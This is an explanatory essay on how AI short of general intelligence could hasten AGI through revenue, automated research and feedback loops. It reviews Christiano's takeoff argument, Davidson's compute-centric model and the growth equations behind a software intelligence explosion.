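# How AI Short of General Intelligence Could Speed the Arrival of AGI

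## What the thresholds are and how they could feed back into progress

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do. The AI systems of 2026 fall short of that, but customers already pay large sums for them, and the companies that build them use them to help build the next ones. So AI well short of AGI might bring AGI closer, either by bringing in revenue that funds more computing power or by doing some of the research.

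Whether AI short of general intelligence speeds the arrival of AGI depends on three questions. Does AI useful enough to have these effects need much less development than AGI? Does reaching it speed up later progress? What conditions in research, hardware and finance are needed for the speed-up to be more than slight?

### Three thresholds

Definitions of AGI vary mostly in how high they set the bar. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, scored from 0% to 100% using the kinds of test psychologists give to people. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, sets a higher bar, requiring a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. The higher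 the bar, the more progress is needed to get from useful AI to AGI, and the more time a speed-up could save. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that Hassabis's wording ignores physical tasks such as moving about. That omission matters little for AI research, which people do mostly at a keyboard, but it matters more for building chip factories.

Two lesser thresholds may come first. AI reaches the *economic threshold* when it does enough paid work to change how much people invest in AI. It reaches the *research threshold* when it noticeably speeds up AI progress by doing AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a stricter version of the research threshold in its safety policy. According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, this version is met when Anthropic sees or expects progress at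 twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI doing research rather than, say, a larger supply of chips. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, based on measurements discussed later.

A system can pass any one of these thresholds without passing the others. The chatbots of 2023 to 2025 are a fair example of passing the economic one alone. The news article *OpenAI's Financial Gamble* reports that revenue at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, grew from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, while its computing capacity grew from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. Those products could not do most jobs, and their value to researchers was uncertain. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, cites a well-known study in which AI tools slowed some programmers down. In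 October 2026, when annual revenue from the leading models was running at about $100 billion, 80,000 Hours judged that AI still could not do most jobs.

A company might reach the research threshold with a model that it trains on its own code and experiment records and never sells. Toner and colleagues think a company could conceivably automate AI research completely and still lack the data to make its systems useful in other industries. Such a model would speed up the company's research but would not be useful for work such as accounting.

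AGI could arrive before either of the lesser thresholds is met if it were expensive enough to run. Models give better answers when they compute for longer, and 80,000 Hours estimates that a user could pay 100,000 times more to get capabilities that would otherwise be two years away. The first AGI might be built this way and be too expensive to sell widely or to staff a laboratory with. AGI is defined by what a system can do, but the economic and research thresholds also depend on its price and on how many copies a company can run.

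### What goes into AI progress

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) traces AI progress to two sources, more computing power ("compute") and better software. Developers get more compute by spending more money or using better chips, and they usually use more data along with it. Software covers the model's design, the training method, the techniques for gathering good data, and the "scaffolding" of ordinary programs that gives a finished model its tools and memory.

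Software improves through *research labour*, meaning the thinking, coding and analysis done by people or AI systems. Toner and colleagues divide this work roughly by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, puzzle over unexpected results and decide which projects get compute. Research engineers write code, monitor experiments to keep them from crashing, fix bugs, and build datasets and simulated environments. In mid-2025, AI seemed to help most with engineering, especially coding. A tool can therefore save a lot of labour without speeding up decisions about what to try.

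AI companies use compute to train final models (*training compute*), test research ideas (*experiment compute*), and run finished models (*inference compute*). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, the generation of artificial training data, and basic research. This estimate covers one company in one year, but it suggests that extra researchers, human or artificial, may be of limited use without extra chips to test their ideas.

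Data includes ordinary text, problems with checkable answers, and simulated workplaces where a model can practise. Money can buy all of these inputs, but chips and data centres take time to build.

Researchers often fold training compute and software into one number, *effective compute*:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a method gets out of a given amount of compute. 80,000 Hours estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year. The compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen tenfold every two years, or slightly more than threefold a year. Multiplied together, these rates mean that effective compute grows about twelvefold a year.

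If AI doubled the pace of software progress, efficiency would rise ninefold a year instead of threefold, and effective compute would grow 36-fold a year instead of twelvefold. That is about 5.2 doublings a year instead of 3.6, so overall progress would be only about 1.4 times as fast.

Multiplying research labour also speeds up software progress by less than the same factor, because labour is only one of the things that produce better software. *Uplift* is the factor by which AI multiplies the output of research labour, and *acceleration* is the factor by which overall capability progress speeds up. Cotra works backwards from an acceleration of two, which would require software progress to run perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, the uplift has to be the square of that figure. After allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the required uplift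 somewhere between four and nine. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but the conclusion that uplift has to exceed acceleration does not. A company's report that its researchers get four times as much done therefore does not mean that AI is improving four times as fast.

Effective compute is also an imperfect measure. Forethought points out that some of the most valuable software advances let a model do something new, which is hard to express as a saving in compute. For example, OpenAI made ChatGPT by training an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold an informative conversation and giving it a convenient interface. Nobody has a good estimate of how many doublings of efficiency that was worth. Effective compute also doesn't show how many more doublings AGI would take.

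### Three loops

The best-known feedback loop is in AI research itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute explains in its *Technical primer* that as AI improves, it can take on more of the research, which can lead to still better AI. In practice, a team has its model code and run experiments, gets through more ideas in a month, and builds the successful ones into the next model, which can then take on work the last one got wrong. According to the institute, as of November 2026 AI systems also proposed and tested their own ideas in some projects, while people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. The institute adds that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Toner and colleagues report that some observers see AI's role in research as just another improvement in tools, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

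A second loop runs through the market. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI writes that "adoption drives revenue, and revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation." Better models then bring in more customers. A later OpenAI essay, *Building abundant intelligence*, adds that customers supply feedback from real use and a clearer view of future demand, which makes the next investment easier to justify.

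OpenAI's revenue and computing capacity both grew about tenfold between 2023 and 2025. That fits the loop, but it also fits a simpler explanation, in which investors paid for the chips in advance and the chips then let the company serve more customers. Chips that are serving customers are also not available for research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies that the 2025 budget was about $17 billion. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* separately projected that the company's research and development compute would come to about $9 billion in 2025. If both figures are about right, only around half of the 2025 budget went towards making better models.

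AI can also improve the chips, training code and data that developers use to make AI. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* gives the example of AlphaChip, an AI system that designs component layouts Google uses in its own AI chips. It also mentions kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. AI is well suited to improving kernels because a machine can check within moments whether a new version runs faster.

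Models can similarly help produce training data for their successors where answers can be checked. 80,000 Hours describes a developer giving a model 100,000 mathematics problems, keeping only the correct solutions and training the next model on them. That model can solve harder problems, and those solutions provide better training data for the model after it. At the CSET workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a leading AI company said he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself.

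This third loop overlaps with the research loop, since writing kernels and building environments is part of an engineer's job. It may be more useful to separate the loops by speed. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats software, chip technology and chip production as separate feedback loops. A faster kernel can be used the same day, but a better chip design has to wait until a factory makes the chip, and making more chips than existing factories can produce requires building new ones.

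### A one-time gain, a faster pace, or a pace that keeps rising

The claim that AI "speeds up" AI progress can mean three different things. Suppose a measure of AI progress starts at 1 and doubles every year without help from AI, and AGI arrives when the measure reaches 1,024, after ten doublings. These numbers are invented and only illustrate the shape of growth in each case.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Time to reach 1,024 |
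|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 10 years |
| One-time gain | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 9 years |
| Lasting higher rate | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 5 years |
| Rate that keeps rising | 1 | 4 | 32 | 512 | 16,384 | 3.2 years |

With a one-time gain, the measure doubles one extra time in the first year and then returns to its old pace, so AGI arrives a year early. With a lasting higher rate, it doubles twice every year, which halves the wait. In the bottom row, it doubles twice in the first year, three times in the second, four times in the third, and so on.

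After one year all three cases stand at 4. Someone with only that year's figures would know that AI had helped but not which row the later figures would follow. Real data are much messier, so it is not surprising that Toner and colleagues doubt whether new evidence on automation will settle the dispute between people who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau.

According to Cotra, a fixed uplift probably wouldn't make progress permanently faster, even if researchers became four times as productive and stayed that way. Researchers find the easier improvements first, and each new one takes more work than the last. Before AI helped much, companies held their pace by hiring more people and buying more compute every year. A burst of AI help uses up the easier discoveries sooner, after which the pace drifts back towards whatever the growth in people and compute can support. A fixed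 uplift is therefore closer to a one-time gain, though one that may take years to play out. The uplift would have to keep growing to hold a faster pace, and grow faster and faster for the pace to keep rising. The growth equations behind the case for automated research address whether AI could supply that without any new chips.

Progress can also accelerate for ever without becoming infinite at a finite date, as in the bottom row of the table. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the time taken to go round the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. That is hard to achieve while training a new model takes months.

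The idea of accelerating progress goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

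Good's argument starts with a machine that already surpasses any human. His conclusion doesn't automatically follow for machines below that level, which do some of the work while people do the rest. Toner and colleagues describe four ways this division of work could develop. AI might take over a growing share of the research, with its boost to productivity rising from perhaps 20% to tenfold and beyond. It might take over the same share while discoveries become so hard to make that capabilities level off anyway. Some tasks might be hard to automate and slow down the rest of the research, a pattern engineers call Amdahl's law. Or progress might keep requiring new kinds of work that only people can do, so it could be very fast and still depend on them.

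Which of these happens depends on whether AI can do the tasks that limit progress, and on whether its help grows faster than the problems get harder. AI's help also saves more time the earlier it arrives. In the table, doubling the pace from the start brings AGI five years closer. If AI can double the pace only once the measure has reached 512, the measure has one doubling left, and the help saves six months.

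## The case that useful AI arrives early and shortens the road

Moderately capable systems have time to bring in money and do research if they exist for years before AGI, but little time if AGI comes from one sudden breakthrough.

### Christiano's argument for gradual progress

The best-known argument for gradual progress is in *Takeoff speeds*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018). He argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the finished version, so somebody will probably build it first. A system only slightly worse than an extraordinarily capable one would still be enormously valuable, and people would use it. The world should therefore already be changing fast by the time extraordinarily capable AI arrives. Christiano expected AI that could grow the world economy by perhaps 50% a year to come before AI that could grow it by 100%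 a year, probably by some years.

Christiano also made a testable prediction that world output should double over some complete four-year period before it doubles within any single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with a recent rate of about 3%. He calls this outcome "slow takeoff", a name that can mislead because on this view weaker AI has large effects sooner, and those effects can make the strongest systems arrive earlier. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he says most of the disagreement is about the period before anyone builds powerful AGI.

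In the 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared economic history with Christiano's best guess that each doubling of world output would take about half as long as the one before. Each of the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 took between a third and a half as long as its predecessor, so acceleration of that kind has happened before, though over centuries. Davidson expected growth to accelerate more abruptly, with a couple of doublings taking only a third or a quarter as long as the previous one.

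Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, disputed the claim that a slightly worse AI would be almost as useful. He argued that a forerunner can contain 95% of the technology and have almost none of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor started working, the nearly finished pile of uranium still produced no useful power. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of the effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas developers improve AI to make it useful, so its usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a small change in design can bring a very wide range of new abilities. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on their debate, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about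 a one-in-three chance.

Events since then fit part of Christiano's picture, because AI with real commercial value did come before AGI. But the leading models' revenue of about $100 billion a year is only about 0.1% of world output, far too little to double it in four years. The early arrival of useful AI also doesn't rule out a sudden last step. Yudkowsky also expected regulation and bureaucracy to limit how much weaker systems add to economic growth. These barriers matter less for AI research, since a company can use a model in its own laboratory without waiting for customers or regulators.

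### Biological anchors and what they left out

Christiano's argument gives no dates, but Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" forecast does, by combining three quantities. The hardest to estimate was the number of arithmetic operations needed to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody could measure that, so Cotra used the human brain's computation, which a common estimate puts at around 10¹⁵ operations per second, as a rough guide to how large a model might have to be. The number of operations needed for training then depended on how long the model had to work on each example. If a few seconds were enough, training would take relatively few operations, but if each example took a month, it would take more than 100,000 times as many.

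Cotra also made estimates based on the computation a person's brain does while growing up and the computation done over all of evolution. These estimates were very different, so Cotra spread the forecast's probability across them and reserved some for the possibility that no amount of computation would be enough.

The other two quantities were trends. Better algorithms would lower the requirement, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets would enlarge the biggest training run. AGI would become possible when the biggest run met the requirement. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives the forecast's median date as 2053.

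In this forecast, algorithms improve at the same pace whatever AI can do at the time, even if a system could do half of all AI research. If such systems do help, the trends steepen before they meet, and AGI comes sooner than forecast. How much sooner depends mostly on how far ahead of AGI those systems appear, which Davidson set out to estimate.

### How far apart useful AI and AGI might be

Davidson's model measures AI by the share of cognitive tasks it can do, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. Cognitive tasks include the thinking in physical jobs, such as a plumber's choice of how to fix a leak. AI counts as able to do a task only if using it would be profitable and organisations could adapt their work within a year if they made it a priority. The model's "takeoff" runs from when AI could do 20% of these tasks, worth about $10 trillion a year, to when it could do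 all of them. Davidson chose 20% because a few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, might account for 5%, while at 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

The central number is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AGI. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times, but anything from ten times to 100 million times seemed plausible. Several rough comparisons informed the guess:

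- OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which makes it about 100,000-fold.
- Among people, a brain 10% larger goes with about five extra IQ points. Stretched a long way, that makes a brain ten times larger worth about 120 points, which seemed enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute, so this comparison gives a gap of about 100-fold.
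- If AI can learn 20% of tasks from examples that take seconds but needs month-long examples for the rest, the gap is more than 100,000-fold.

The comparison with brains treats ability as a single scale, but AI is often superhuman at one task and poor at the next. That unevenness could let it do 20% of tasks long before it could do the rest. Davidson's companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gives a parallel: machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most people farmed, without coming close to taking over all of them. But it is hard to hand over part of a job when its tasks depend on one another. If AI can't usefully do a fifth of a job until it can nearly do the whole job, the gap between doing 20% of tasks and doing all of them is small.

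The model interpolates between the effective compute needed for AI to do 20% of all tasks and the amount needed for 100%. With the best-guess gap, AI can do half of all tasks once effective compute has risen about 50-fold from the 20% point, and the other half takes a further 190-fold rise. In the model, AI research is also somewhat easier to automate than the economy as a whole, because it has plenty of code to learn from and involves little physical work. When AI can do 20% of all tasks, it may be able to do 40% of those in AI research.

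### How AI's help feeds back in the model

Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in AI research. Researchers can then spend all their time on the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much work. If AI at least keeps up with what people used to do on its own half, research output doubles. When AI does a fraction *f* of the tasks, this effect alone multiplies output by

1 / (1 − *f*)

AI could also do far more work on its tasks than people did, until the tasks still done by people limit research output. How soon that happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. A value of zero means it can't make up for it at all. Davidson's guess works out at about two-thirds, though he calls the economic evidence behind it only weakly relevant. At that value, unlimited AI work could raise the gain to at most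 the cube of the figure above. Automating half the tasks then multiplies research output by between two and eight, and automating 20% multiplies it by between 1.25 and about two.

Davidson estimated from past data that algorithmic efficiency doubles about 1.25 times whenever cumulative software research doubles. That total takes longer to double as it grows, so a one-off boost to research fades in this model too. Compute for experiments is a separate input that research labour cannot fully replace.

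Investment speeds up at a point Davidson calls "wake up", when AI can do about 6% of cognitive tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year, and investors and governments see how much AI could be worth. Spending on hardware research then grows 17% a year, up from about 4%, and spending on software research grows 25% a year, up from about 20%. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a limit, after which compute grows only as fast as the world can buy more chips.

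Davidson took these rates partly from past booms in semiconductors and wartime munitions. They are assumptions about what investors would do, and they don't account for whether the investment would be profitable. A later economic model, GATE, instead calculates investment from its expected returns.

### Crossing a 10,000-fold gap

A simplified calculation gives a baseline for how much time AI's help could save. Davidson estimated that human investment alone would multiply effective compute by about 3.2 a year on average, or about tenfold every two years. A 10,000-fold gap is four tenfold increases, so crossing it without AI's help would take about eight years.

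Now suppose that AI contributes, that each tenfold increase raises *f*, the share of tasks AI can do, by 20 percentage points, and that progress runs at 1 / (1 − *f*) times its unaided pace. Progress is then 1.25 times as fast at the start, twice as fast when AI can do half the tasks, and five times as fast when it can do 80%.

| Effective compute, compared with AI that does 20% of tasks | Share of tasks AI can do | Years at a constant rate | Years with AI's help |
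|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 times | 20% to 40% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 to 100 times | 40% to 60% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 to 1,000 times | 60% to 80% | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 times | 80% to 100% | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Whole gap | 20% to 100% | 8.0 | 3.2 |

AI's help cuts the time by a factor of 2.5, roughly what Davidson found in the full simulations. The calculation is generous because it assumes AI speeds up spending and chip-making as much as research, and it ignores the growing difficulty of finding new improvements. The 0.2 years in the last row is also hard to believe, since training a large model can take longer than that (about ten weeks). But even if the final two tenfold increases took a full year each, the whole crossing would take only 4.4 years.

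The time saved is more sensitive to how fast AI improves without help. At the more recent rate of about twelvefold a year, closing the same gap takes 3.7 years without AI's help and 1.5 years with it. AI still cuts the time by a factor of 2.5, but that saves about two years instead of nearly five.

### What the full model found

The full model adds delays and bottlenecks that the simple calculation leaves out. With Davidson's best guesses, going from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them takes about 12 years if AI doesn't help with the work, and about five if it does. Davidson also ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from a range of plausible values. The median fell to about three years, partly because Davidson threw out runs that implied AI could already do more in 2023 than it visibly could, and this removed many of the larger gaps. A tenth of the remaining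 runs took less than ten months, and another tenth took more than 12 years.

Given the same training requirement for AGI, about 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms, biological anchors puts AGI in 2050 and Davidson's model puts it in 2044. Davidson attributes about six years of speed-up to AI's help before AGI and about two to faster growth in spending, while other changes make the date slightly later. The best-guess date moves roughly another five years earlier if models can make up for a smaller training run by running longer on each problem.

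The model also supports Christiano's claim that a slow takeoff can mean an earlier AGI. Suppose AGI needs 10³⁶ operations. If AI that can do 20% of tasks needs one ten-thousandth as many, it arrives at 10³² and can help with everything after that. If it needs one hundredth as many, it arrives at 10³⁴, and people have to get from 10³² to 10³⁴ largely by themselves. When Davidson held the difficulty of AGI fixed and made takeoff two years shorter, AGI arrived three years later.

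Even if AGI is very hard to build, it could still arrive by 2060 if the world builds, by about 2040, AI useful enough to bring AGI within another couple of decades. Such AI could be much easier to build than AGI itself, so Davidson raised the probability of AGI by 2060.

### The 2025 re-run

A re-run of the model in early 2025 changed two inputs. One was the annual growth in effective compute, which rose from about 2.5-fold to about twelvefold based on newer data from Epoch AI. That change alone moved the projected date at which AI could do all economic tasks from 2040 to late 2034.

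The other change was to assume that the best models of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and to count upwards from there using Davidson's guess at the remaining gap. By itself, this lowered the requirement for AGI 5,000-fold, from 10³⁶ operations to about 2×10³², and moved the original date to 2032. With both changes, the model's date for full automation was late 2028. Allowing for slower growth in spending and a range of other assumptions brought the re-run's final estimate to about 2030, with a conservative scenario in the mid-2030s.

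The growth figure in the update is fairly solid because it comes from measurements. The new training requirement is much less certain because it combines a guess about how much research AI could do in 2024 with a guess about the gap, and an error in either one directly shifts the predicted date. In the most aggressive scenario, AI could already do 10% of research tasks and would do every task by the end of 2026. That looks very unlikely now that October 2026 has passed with AI still unable to do most jobs.

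AI's help also saved less time in the re-run, because faster progress from other causes already made AGI arrive sooner. In the central scenario, larger data centres and ordinary progress in algorithms would be nearly enough to reach AGI by 2030 even without AI's help, which brought the date forward by only one or two years.

### Criticisms and Davidson's replies

The most obvious weakness is that nobody has measured the gap, although in Davidson's own tests only the training requirement for AGI had more influence on the length of takeoff. Davidson responded by reporting results across a wide range of gaps and arguing that any forecast needs some such scale, because AI could do less than 1% of tasks at the time, AGI could do all of them, and the forecast has to describe the range in between. That is a fair reason to include the number in the model, but it gives no reason to trust 10,000 over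 100 or a million.

The model also assumes that when AI takes over a task, everyone who did it switches at once to the tasks that remain. The 1 / (1 − *f*) speed-up depends on this assumption. Davidson accepts that AGI would be delayed if people switched more slowly, but expects the effect to be small if AI mostly takes over parts of jobs. A programmer who no longer writes routine code can spend that time designing experiments, while a specialist whose whole job disappears may not be able to do any of the remaining work.

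The model leaves out data. If AI needs records of skilled work or realistic practice environments that take years to assemble, more compute won't close the gap as quickly as the model predicts. Davidson replies that the omission could bias the result in either direction, since investment and AI's own help might also produce data faster. But he concedes that, unlike other inputs, the supply of high-quality data was not already doubling every one to three years.

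The model also omits any delay between developing an AI system and using it. Davidson thinks these delays will be short in AI research and chip production, which don't face customers and attract less regulation. Across the wider economy, the companion post's guess is that actual adoption will take about ten years, compared with about three for the abilities themselves. After weighing the model's limitations, Davidson lengthened the estimated takeoff by about 30% in general, but added about ten percentage points to the chance that it lasts less than a year because of a sudden jump in ability.

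A more technical criticism concerns how the model interpolates compute requirements across tasks. One critic raised the compute needed for AGI a thousandfold while leaving the compute for 20% of tasks unchanged. This should not have affected the easier tasks, but the model brought forward "wake up", the date at which extra investment begins, by about two and a half years. The formula stretches the whole range of tasks together, so raising the compute needed for the hardest tasks lowers it for the easiest. Davidson's defence is that if tasks above the 20% mark need similar amounts of compute, tasks below it probably do too. That may be so, but it is an assumption, and it affects the date of "wake up".

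The same critic questioned whether a slower takeoff brings AGI forward. In the model, widening the gap changes nothing else. In reality, whatever makes the last tasks hard to automate could also make them a worse bottleneck for research, and could prevent extra thinking time from making up for a smaller training run. When the critic made both changes along with widening the gap, AGI arrived later than in Davidson's best guess, even though the compute needed to train it was the same.

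## The case that automated research alone is enough

In Davidson's model, progress speeds up because AI does research, investors spend more and the world makes more chips. A bolder claim is that automated research would be enough by itself. If a company automated AI research and never bought another chip, its AI might still improve faster and faster, which supporters call a *software intelligence explosion*.

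Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this argument for Forethought in 2025. Once AI does the research, each gain in software efficiency lets the company run more AI researchers on the chips it already owns, and those researchers look for the next gain. But improvements also get harder to find. Eth and Davidson thought an intelligence explosion was fairly likely if AI came to do all the research, but they were not confident either way.

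Chan, Winter and colleagues reached a similar view in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026). The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so the idea now has prominent support. But Eth and Davidson are also co-authors, and the paper uses much the same model, so it is not independent confirmation. The forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also think software alone could sustain acceleration, but expect the acceleration to come mainly from AI's judgement about which experiments to run.

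### The growth equation

The argument borrows an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *L* the amount of research labour. Then efficiency improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(1 − β)

Here the constant δ represents how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, but if it is 0.6, they make only about 50% more. The exponent β represents how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises. When β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces a smaller percentage gain each year.

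Human researchers don't multiply when software improves, but AI researchers do. If AI does all the research, a model that needs half as much computation can run twice as many copies on the same chips. With a stock of compute *C*, research labour is

*L* = *C* · *A*

Putting this into the first equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ · *C*^λ · *A*^(1 + λ − β)

Whether efficiency growth speeds up or slows down now depends on the exponent of *A*. If the exponent equals one, efficiency grows by the same percentage every year. If it is below one, percentage growth slows down, and if it is above one, percentage growth keeps speeding up even though *C* never changes. The exponent is above one exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently, when λ/β is greater than one. This ratio is *r*, the returns to research effort.

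The ratio is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If the number of human researchers grows by a steady 10% a year and *r* is 2, then under the equation efficiency grows by about 20% a year in the long run. Economists can therefore estimate *r* from the history of human research, before anyone has automated it. Chan and colleagues use central estimates ranging from 1.2 to 1.9, and most of the margins of error extend below one.

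The notation can be confusing because Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, rather than the ratio λ/β. Both exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, but their values can otherwise differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and Ord's *r* is 1.1.

### How fast an explosion would be

Each doubling of efficiency multiplies its percentage growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. The table below assumes that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling takes six months, which is close to Forethought's estimate of the recent pace.

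| | β = 0.5 (*r* = 1.2) | β = 0.6 (*r* = 1) | β = 0.75 (*r* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6.0 months | 6 months | 6.0 months |
| Second doubling | 5.6 months | 6 months | 6.7 months |
| Fifth doubling | 4.5 months | 6 months | 9.1 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 6 months | 15.3 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 3.7 years | 5.0 years | 8.3 years |

When β is 0.5, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, so even an endless series of doublings would take only about 7.5 years in total. When β is 0.75, each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last, so progress continues but keeps slowing.

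An *r* of 1.2 counts as explosive, but growth would hardly look explosive at first. After two years, efficiency would have doubled about four and a half times, compared with four times at a steady pace. Progress would become ten times as fast only after about 33 doublings, which would take almost seven years. By then efficiency would have risen roughly ten-billion-fold, and software may well reach its limits before that.

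Chan and colleagues describe a much faster case. They average estimates from three areas of AI research to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which makes each doubling 24% shorter than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. Reaching that speed requires efficiency to rise only a few hundredfold.

Much of the difference comes from λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers working at once more than doubles what they get done. If λ were 0.6 and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years. *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how soon the speed-up is forecast to arrive also depends on λ.

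The same arithmetic implies infinitely many doublings within the first 19 months, less than two months after the tenfold mark. The equation must have stopped describing reality by then. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and add that economists have tested such equations only on technologies that improved by a few per cent a year.

### The jump before the acceleration

The calculations so far start from today's pace of progress, but full automation might immediately make research much faster. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy, so a company that has just trained a model can use the same chips to run a very large number of copies. Forethought estimated that this number was probably in the hundreds of thousands for the leading models of early 2025, and expected it to reach many millions within a few years.

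Chan and colleagues make a similar estimate from the amount of text that models produce. OpenAI has enough chips to generate around ten trillion tokens, or fragments of words, every day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about half a million tokens in attempts lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do 20 million working days of research every day. Allowing for error, the range is 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies employ only thousands of researchers.

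This estimate is generous. It counts all the chips OpenAI uses to run its models, including those that serve customers. It also assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher would need no more compute to run than current models. Forethought warns that the first such systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to do as much useful work as a person does in one second, which would cancel most of the advantage in numbers. A shortage of compute for experiments could also leave many of these AI researchers with little to do.

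Even a modest jump in research speed could matter more than the exact value of *r*. Suppose full automation makes research five times as fast from the first day. Every time in the table is then divided by five, so ten doublings take about nine months when *r* is 1.2 and 20 months when it is 0.8. Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient, and if that were enough for AGI, AI would get there quickly in either case. Forethought similarly argues that even if an explosion "fizzles", software alone might still improve AI for a year or so about as fast as software, chips and spending together do now.

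### Why the feedback could start before full automation

The equation *L* = *C* · *A* holds only if AI does all the research. Forethought has in mind AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company, and such a system might be close to AGI. If so, the explosion would start too late to bring AGI forward by much, although it could take AI well beyond human ability soon afterwards.

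Supporters have two replies. The first is that AI may master AI research well before most other work. Chan and colleagues point out that AI research often has clear measures of success. Automating it would also give a company a large advantage over its competitors, and AI companies have unmatched data on how their own staff work. An AI could then excel at AI research while still doing poorly at other work, such as managing a hospital, and its research could help close that gap.

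The other reply is that AI can speed up research before it can do all of it, as in Davidson's model. As AI does more of the research, each improvement in software speeds up a larger part of it.

A small change to the equation shows how much automation this might take. Suppose AI does a fraction *f* of the research tasks, the number of human researchers stays fixed, and extra AI labour can partly make up for the shortage of human labour (an elasticity of substitution of one). Labour then grows in proportion to *A*^*f* instead of *A*, and progress accelerates by itself when *f* × *r* exceeds one. With an *r* of 1.2, AI would have to do more than 83% of the tasks, but with an *r* of 1.9, 53% would be enough.

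That result depends on how easily AI labour can substitute for human labour. If substitution is harder than the result requires, as Davidson guessed, the tasks that people still do eventually limit progress. Automating any fixed share of tasks short of 100% would then not be enough to keep progress accelerating, and AI would have to keep taking over more of them.

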